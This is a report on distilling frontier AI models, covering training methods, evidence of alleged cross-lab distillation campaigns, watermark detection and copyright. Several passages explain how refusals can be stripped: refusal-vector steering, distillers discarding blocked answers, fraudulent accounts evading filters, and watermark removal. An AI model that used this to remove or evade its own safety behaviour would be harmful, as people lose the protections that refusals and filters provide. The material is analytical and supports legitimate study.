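# Distillation of frontier models and the loss of safety training in copies

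## What distillation is and what safety training adds

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Its developer wants it to behave like the teacher but doesn't want to repeat the work of creating the teacher.

AI labs routinely distil their own models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba distilled two of its large models into six smaller ones, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the same practice at Google. Labs also distil each other's models. Elon Musk testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (quoted in Sokhansanj, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation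 attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of copying the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but still calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

"Distillation" once usually meant training a student model on the teacher's probabilities. As Sokhansanj explains, the term now also covers training on the teacher's written answers and using the teacher as a judge. Each method requires something different from the teacher.

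### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. A reader of the finished text sees only the tokens the model drew.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built their method on the information that a single answer leaves out. One of their examples was an image classifier. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. Ratios like this show which things the teacher treats as similar. The trouble is that such small numbers hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit $z_i$ by a temperature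 $T$ before converting it:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" assigns logits of 6 to Canberra, 2 to Sydney and 0 to Melbourne. At $T=1$, the ordinary setting, the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At $T=4$ they are about 63%, 23% and 14%, so the ranking of the wrong answers has a substantial effect on what the student learns.

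The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets, a measure of disagreement that reaches zero only when they match:

$$L_{\text{match}} = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)}{p_i^{\text{student}}(T)}$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the teacher by roughly $1/T^2$. Without it, the signal from the correct labels would outweigh the teacher's when a developer trains on both. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy instead of a divergence. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the cross-entropy equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other. For a language model, the developer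 sums this loss over all token positions.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It missed many 3s at first, mostly because its learned bias towards answering "3" was too low. After they corrected that bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, despite having trained on none. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

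In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the most common version, in which each token $\hat{y}_t$ of the student's answer to a prompt $x$ gets the score

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

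Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives the token, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to produce that token. Because the scoring uses the student's own writing, the student gets guidance after its own mistakes, which a teacher's polished answer would never contain. Song and Zheng note that when a student only imitates fixed examples, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the answer's length.

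Some researchers also credit on-policy training with preserving what the student already knew, which would matter a good deal for refusals. But much of the evidence for this comes from comparisons that changed several parts of the training recipe at once, according to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), whose own experiments count against the view that on-policy training is always preferable.

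Both variants require the teacher's token probabilities. A lab has these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned during training) are free to download. A customer of a closed model usually gets only text. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, saw no evidence that distillers of closed models were obtaining full token probabilities.

### Training on the teacher's text

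Black-box distillation gets by on text alone. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token the teacher wrote adds 0.02 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 98%, and 4.6 if the student gave it 1%. Developers use the same next-token loss to fine-tune a model on text written by people. Kim and Rush (2016) developed this kind of distillation for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained the student on the translations.

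A single stored answer shows only that the teacher wrote "Canberra", and gives the student no information about Sydney or Melbourne. But a teacher that samples from its probabilities will write "Sydney" about 1.8% of the time. Averaged over enough sampled answers, the text loss trains the student towards the same probabilities as the matching loss at $T=1$. Text therefore reveals the teacher's probabilities, but only gradually, over many answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, likewise says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

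The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, which a model writes before its final answer. A developer who has the trace puts it in front of the answer, and the same loss then trains the student on both. Companies usually hide full traces from customers, partly for this reason, but Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes several labs that got Claude to reveal them.

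Sources disagree about how much ability passes this way. Song and Zheng cite a 2023 finding that a student can closely imitate the style of a teacher's answers and still be less competent. Anthropic reports that its own distillation research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools), using fewer exchanges than real distillers have collected. Anthropic has an interest in the threat looking large, but the older result predates today's reasoning models, and a reasoning trace gives a student much more to learn from than a bare answer does.

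### The teacher as judge

In reinforcement learning a model tries things and training reinforces whatever scores well. A distiller can have the teacher do the scoring. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the teacher grades each one against a list of criteria, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In symbols, training raises the average score

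$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R_{\text{teacher}}(x, y)\right]$$

where $R_{\text{teacher}}(x,y)$ is the teacher's grade for answer $y$. Anthropic's February 2026 post describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way.

A grade from the teacher carries far less information than a page of text, but it applies to what the student itself wrote, including its mistakes. With grades alone, the student's training data need not include any of the teacher's sentences, which matters for deciding whether anyone has copied anything. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that distillers also ask the teacher to explain its grading in detail, and a student can train directly on those explanations.

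### What safety training puts into the weights

A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge but no consistent habit of refusing dangerous requests. Safety training then adds that habit. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, name the two standard methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation leaves out the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. With either method, the model learns to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe if the preferred answer is always a refusal.

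The refusals that safety training produces are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, but they can be surprisingly easy to separate. König and colleagues, following earlier work, recorded the internal activity of two small models on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts and subtracted one average from the other to get a single vector $v$, a direction inside the model that tracks refusal. Without retraining the models, they changed the internal state $h$ to $h + \alpha v$ during writing, with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress refusal. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat originally gave an unsafe answer to one of 100 harmful test prompts. At $\alpha = -0.20$ it gave unsafe answers to 94, and only 1% of its output broke down into nonsense. These models are small and fairly old, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a frontier system, but the experiment shows that a model can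 lose its refusals and stay fluent.

The text loss above helps explain why distillation might have a similar effect. It rewards the student for refusing only if the stored answers include refusals. If a competitor wants coding ability and sends only coding prompts, no term in the loss rewards the student for refusing to help with a nerve agent. Any refusals the student has must come from its own earlier safety training, if it had any and they survive the new training, or from an indirect route such as subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

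Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that holds generally, a distiller could give a student these capabilities without intending to, and the student might or might not also learn the teacher's refusals.

### Safeguards outside the weights

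Refusals are only part of what protects a commercial model. Filters separate from the model scan prompts and answers and block some of them. Account checks establish who the customer is. Companies also monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's September report describes classifiers that block suspected distillation requests, and identity checks for accounts that seem to come from countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that investigates misuse and bans the accounts behind it.

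The lab's filters and account monitoring run on its own side, so a student can't copy them from text. When a filter blocks a prompt, the distiller gets a stock message or an error instead of an answer, and can delete it before training. If the stock message is left in, the student can at most learn to imitate it. Whoever sells the student has to build new filters and hire people to monitor the accounts. If the seller publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the student with no filter at all.

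Public statements about distillation tend not to distinguish refusals, which are trained into a model, from external safeguards such as filters and account checks. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that copies were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The summary of Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes copying capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", a weaker claim. The September claim is necessarily true of filters and account checks, because they are not part of the model. For refusals, it is a prediction about how training affects a particular student model, and experiments can test it. Sokhansanj considers the question unsettled and suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study whether distillation transfers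 safeguards or removes them.

### An invented case

The following case is invented and recurs in later sections. A lab in California sells access to its model under terms of service that forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competing model. A competitor in Shenzhen opens accounts under false names and collects the model's answers to five million prompts. It has only the prompts and the written answers, not the model's weights or token probabilities. It trains a student on them, starting from a model it already owns, and sells the student in Germany and Japan.

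Five million is small compared with the more than 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted between May and July 2026 in the campaign it attributed to Alibaba.

Can the Californian lab stop this? Does the student model still refuse when a customer in Munich or Osaka makes a request that the lab's own model would have declined?

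## How to establish that a model was trained on another model's outputs

A lab that sues over distillation has to show that it took place, and so does anyone who blames distillation for a model's missing refusals. Sometimes the student model's developer admits it. Otherwise, the evidence comes either from the teacher model's provider, which keeps records of who sent which prompts, or from the student's outputs, which may carry traces of the teacher.

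### The provider's records

A provider can log every request with its account, time, network address and payment method. A single request for help with data analysis looks ordinary. According to Anthropic's February 2026 post, a distillation campaign is recognizable because variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

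The company then has to work out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic says the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and that it traced them to specific researchers at the lab through request metadata (information sent along with a prompt). For Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and network infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap.

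Some of these clues are stronger than others. A shared payment card shows that accounts are linked, but doesn't identify who controls them. A match with a roadmap could be a coincidence. Metadata that identifies a named employee is much stronger evidence. The employee might be acting alone, but few people send millions of prompts for a private project.

Anthropic has released three sets of figures. The February post covers three labs. A 10 June letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw, covers Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives the letter's contents. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven labs. In the table, an exchange is one request and the model's answer.

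| Lab | Period | Exchanges | False accounts | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 | no separate count | February |
| Moonshot | before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million | hundreds | February |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million | no separate count | February |
| These three together | before 23 February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | February |
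| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | no count | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day stretch | September |
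| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | September |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | no period | no count | no count | September |

Adding up the exchanges column would double-count some Alibaba exchanges, because the two Alibaba counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June. The totals are also a poor basis for ranking the labs, because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, so DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day, against 250,000 for Moonshot. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day over its three months.

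An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. According to the same report, Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges for training, but the rest may only have served customers. A coding task can also take dozens of exchanges, so 23 million exchanges may contain far fewer completed tasks.

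Dividing the traffic among labs takes judgment too, because several labs may buy access from the same reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A lab can also distil Claude without sending it any prompts. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included other people's conversations with Claude, which SenseTime had bought from data vendors. Searching Anthropic's logs for SenseTime accounts would miss those conversations.

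A provider's records normally show the prompts and answers but not what the customer does with them afterwards on its own computers. Some labs, however, also used Claude as a programmer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write the distillation software and start and monitor training runs, so the provider's logs could contain evidence of the training itself. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the harvested transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A court would care most about this claim because it connects the accounts to products on sale. Outsiders can't check it, though, because Anthropic has published its conclusions and examples but not the logs behind them.

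Other American companies have made similar but less detailed disclosures. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

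### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on the distillation of American models by Chinese companies. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by the end of 2024 and "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' development work. They also list the teacher models they believe each company used, which no single provider could do from its own logs.

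At least one of those lists can't be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight of the twelve models came out after that:

| Listed teacher | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | spring 2025 |
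| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The original R1 cannot have been trained on outputs from any of these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist until after the agencies' time window had closed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do predate R1. The remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product.

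A charitable reading is that the agencies meant later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the updated R1, and GPT-5 to V3.2, so this reading would resolve most of the problems with the dates. But the original R1 is the model that made DeepSeek famous, and at most a few older OpenAI models on the list came out early enough to have been distilled into it.

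Two entries under Moonshot also need care. One listed teacher is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a company can train on that model's answers without an OpenAI account. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report, published two days later, mentions Fable in only one distillation case, in which Zhipu tried to distill it and gave up. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacked or left out, but it would be wrong to cite the advisory and Anthropic as agreeing that Moonshot used Fable to train K3.

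### What developers have written themselves

The easiest evidence to use is a developer's own description of how it trained a model. On 17 November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The paper identifies the teacher, the student and the amount of data, so readers don't have to infer them from payment records.

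That was a university experiment on a model Alibaba had already released. In a paper from April 2025 that is closer to commercial practice, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and then trained smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

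These documents prove that both companies and universities engage in the practice, but not that the campaigns in Anthropic's table took place. Those campaigns are much larger. The smallest has about 14 times as many exchanges as the Shanghai dataset has examples, and the largest has about 14,000 times as many. Reuters found that the Chinese state encouraged distillation in general, especially to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but found no instruction to companies to distil American models.

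### How the accused side answers

China's Ministry of Commerce first replied in July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones to have been distilled from them, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry was denying the practice while calling it widespread in both countries.

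Pretraining a large model takes months, so a very short gap between releases is some evidence that the later model wasn't trained entirely on the newest American model's outputs. But fine-tuning is much quicker, and a developer can pretrain a model on its own and then fine-tune it on the teacher's answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

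After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Neither reply, as translated and reported, addresses the account records. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu they defended distillation as standard practice and were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

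Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September accusation, and DeepSeek had not answered an out-of-hours enquiry, according to Bloomberg, as cited in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Neither company has therefore rebutted the figures in detail, though their silence isn't an admission.

In July, several independent experts told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The American disclosures in September answer these doubts only in part, because they add detail about accounts and traffic but no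 public test of K3 itself.

Musk's testimony about xAI and OpenAI's models gives better support to the ministry's complaint about double standards. When pressed on whether he meant yes, he answered "Partly", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). An admission by an American company is relevant to whether the practice is normal, but not to whether Alibaba's accounts were real.

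Zhang Yiming, the founder of the large Chinese developer ByteDance, forbade its researchers to distil rival models in 2023, according to a report in The Information summarised in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance when Stan wrote in August, and ByteDance is not among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report or the six companies in the advisory. Its absence fits the reported ban, but it could also be absent because nobody had caught it.

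### What a student says about itself

Models sometimes name a competitor when users ask who made them, but this doesn't prove distillation. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, for example, users found it calling itself ChatGPT. Such answers can have several innocent causes. For instance, the web is full of ChatGPT conversations, so a model trained on web text learns that AI assistants often answer "ChatGPT" when asked their name. In December 2023, users reported that Google's Gemini claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu when they asked in Chinese, but hardly anyone concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

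A model's claim to be another model is weak evidence that it was trained on that model's outputs. Li and colleagues tested 27 language models for their 2024 paper, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, and seven misidentified their origins. The researchers compared these models' outputs with those of the models they claimed to be, found no sign of copying, and attributed the mistakes to hallucination. A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled, because a distiller can replace every "Claude" in the training data with "Kimi" before training.

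If Moonshot was relaying some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then a "Kimi" that called itself Claude could actually have been Claude, and its answer would not be evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi. Any other test that queried Kimi through Moonshot's service would have the same problem. 林 concludes that outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but they need an online service's own records to find out which model produced its answers.

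### Similar style

A model trained on another model's outputs (the student) tends to pick up the phrasing of the original (the teacher). In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues distilled students from several known teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Shared grammatical patterns, such as recurring orders of adjectives, nouns and verbs, worked better than shared word sequences, which were unreliable.

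Their task was easier than a lab's because they knew the real teacher was among the candidates. A suspected model may have had no teacher, several, or one that nobody has considered. It may also resemble a supposed teacher because both learned from the same public data, including text that other models wrote.

In 2025, researchers at Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI text, trained three classifiers to recognise writing by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and accepted a result only when all three agreed. On texts from those four families, the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The classifiers attributed about 74% of texts from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI, but R1 belongs to none of the families on which that error rate was measured. They also matched almost none of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4 to any of the four families, although Microsoft says it trained Phi-4 largely on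 synthetic data, much of it from GPT-4o. Because the method missed a model known to have been trained on OpenAI outputs, it is hard to say what a match with R1 proves.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee and colleagues, also from 2025, used both style and self-naming as evidence. It compared models' answers with those of a reference model and used adversarial prompts to provoke contradictions about who had built them. By these measures, most well-known models, Chinese and American, showed strong signs of distillation, with the exceptions of Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The result for Doubao is consistent with the reported ban at ByteDance. However, the scores have no calibrated error rate, and it isn't clear how high a model would score if it had only been trained on web data containing a lot of AI text.

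### A watermark test, step by step

A watermark avoids this problem, because the teacher's owner plants a pattern that a model is unlikely to show by accident. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before generating each token, the teacher uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to pick a fraction $\gamma$ of its vocabulary, say a quarter, as "green" tokens, and adds a small bonus to their logits. The green set changes with the context, so readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than expected by chance.

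Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a watermark can pass from a teacher to a student. They fine-tuned one Llama model on instructions and answers written by another, watermarked Llama model, then detected the watermark in the fine-tuned model. The watermark passed on because the teacher wrote green tokens more often in any given context than it otherwise would have, and training with the text loss raised the student's probabilities for the tokens the teacher wrote.

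Take the invented lab in California, and suppose that it was watermarking its answers before the competitor in Shenzhen began collecting them. It obtains text from the competitor's student and tests the following null hypothesis: the student has never trained on text carrying this key's watermark. If the hypothesis is true, the key has no connection with anything the student learned. Each token then has probability $\gamma$ of being green, like a draw from a shuffled deck. For $N$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the lab computes

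$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and 10,000 tokens, chance gives about 2,500 green tokens with a standard deviation of 43. Before looking at the data, the lab must choose a false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a model that was not trained on its outputs. At a rate of one in 100,000, the lab needs a $z$ of at least 4.26, or 2,685 green tokens. It would therefore reject the null hypothesis at a count of 2,700 but not at 2,600, since chance alone gives at least that many about once in a hundred tests.

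The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, but they are not, because real text repeats phrases. A stock phrase containing green tokens could appear fifty times and raise the count on its own. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of context and token only once. They also avoid scoring patterns that the student has merely copied from a watermarked prompt.

The error rate applies to each test, so the chance of a false accusation grows with the number of tests. A lab that tests 200 innocent rivals at an error rate of one in 100 should expect two false accusations. The lab also needs to correct for multiple tests if it gives each customer a separate key, which could show whose account the training text came from. If it tries 1,000 keys on one student model, an overall error rate of one in 100,000 requires a threshold of about one in 100 million for each key.

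With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues could detect the watermark at a false-positive rate below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. This makes a watermark the best available proof that a particular teacher's output entered a student's training, but it doesn't prove how the output got there. Customers post AI answers online and share them in public datasets, so an honest developer that trains on web data could test positive. The provider's records can show that the developer's staff collected the answers directly.

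Not finding a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the lab may not have used a watermark at the time, or the distiller may have removed it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) shows that a distiller can completely eliminate the inherited watermark by rewriting the training data in a targeted way or by correcting the student's output afterwards. Correcting the output removed the watermark without losing what the student had learned from the teacher.

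### Newer fingerprints

An ordinary watermark carries over to the student largely by chance, and making it strong enough to survive training can worsen the teacher's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu et al., 2026) addresses this trade-off. The method uses a second model as a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which token choices would leave the most detectable trace after fine-tuning, and the teacher favors those tokens. On mathematics problems and general conversation, it gave stronger detection than earlier methods for the same loss of quality, including when the student's architecture differed from the stand-in's.

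*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes a method that needs no planted signal. They observed that a distilled model gives nearly every token of its answer a very high probability when it was trained on the question, and produces more low-probability tokens when the question is new. The method uses these probabilities to score each question. On one set of reasoning data, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, it identified 47% of the questions the distilled model had trained on.

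A 1% error rate would be far too high for an accusation based on one question, but the Californian lab has a log of five million prompts. It could score a few thousand of them, score a few thousand similar prompts that nobody ever sent, and test whether the student's scores differ between the two groups. If the student was never trained on the logged prompts, randomly shuffling the group labels should make no systematic difference. The share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one gives the false-positive rate. The lab would need the student's token probabilities, which in practice means its weights. It would also have to leave out questions from public collections, since the student could have been trained on those with somebody else's answers.

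Tests that compare two models' weights can be very good at showing that someone took an open-weight model, retrained it and released it under a new name. But they would find no relationship between the lab's model and the invented competitor's, however many answers the competitor had collected, because it started from a model of its own and never had the lab's weights.

### How much of the ability came from the teacher

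Even if a Californian lab traces the accounts to Shenzhen and finds its watermark in the student model, it still can't tell how good the student would have been without the teacher's answers. To find out, someone would have to train the same starting model twice, once with those answers and once with a comparable amount of other data, and compare the results. Hinton and colleagues could measure how much their large network helped the small one because they trained the small one with and without the large network's outputs. For a commercial model, usually only its developer has what is needed to repeat the training.

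A stronger test result doesn't necessarily mean that a student model learned more from its teacher, because the result also depends on how many tokens the lab tests. If 26% of a student's tokens are green, instead of the 25% expected by chance, $z$ is 2.3 for 10,000 tokens and 7.3 for 100,000. The probability of such a result by chance falls from about one in a hundred to less than one in a trillion, even though the student hasn't changed. The number of exchanges with the teacher is also an unreliable measure, since a million easy questions may teach a student less than ten thousand hard ones answered with full working.

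People who accept that distillation happened can still disagree about its importance. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. None of these sources has published the comparison that would settle the matter. Stan notes that several of the smaller Chinese labs Anthropic accused have overtaken ByteDance since the reported ban, which is some evidence for the accusers' view. But rival labs differ in many other ways, so one company's lag isn't enough to isolate the effect of distillation.

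## Whether copyright covers model outputs and collections of facts

Once a lab has proved that a competitor trained on its model's answers, it needs a law that forbids the training. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies, including people who never accepted the lab's terms of service, but copyright protects only an author's original expression, and in most countries a model's answer has no author. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, doubt that American copyright offers meaningful protection against distillation. A lab has more grounds to claim copyright in its model's answers in Britain, India and China.

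### Whether the text has a human author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a US copyright in a picture that his AI system had made. He listed the system as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on 2 March 2026, so the ruling stands. The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

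Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously, so the judges never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone generally give users too little control over the output to make them its authors. People can still claim their edits, their creative selection or arrangement of outputs, and any of their own writing that remains in the output. In 2023 the Office had refused to register a Midjourney picture that won Jason Allen a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts to make it, but the Office refused because he wouldn't disclaim the parts that Midjourney had made. The Office's view doesn't bind the courts, as Hulse and colleagues point out, but most courts have so far agreed with it.

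In the invented case, nobody shapes the answers even as much as Allen shaped the picture. The competitor's software sends five million prompts in bulk, and the lab's staff never see the answers before they go out.

The lab's best reply is that its staff shaped the answers in advance. They chose the training text, wrote sample answers, ranked drafts and decided what tone the model should take. Copyright has never required an author to make every mark by hand. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and lighting, even though a camera had produced the image.

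But Sarony made those choices for one picture, whereas the lab's staff made theirs for all the model's answers and couldn't have predicted any particular one. Their work may well give the answers a recognisable style, but copyright doesn't protect style.

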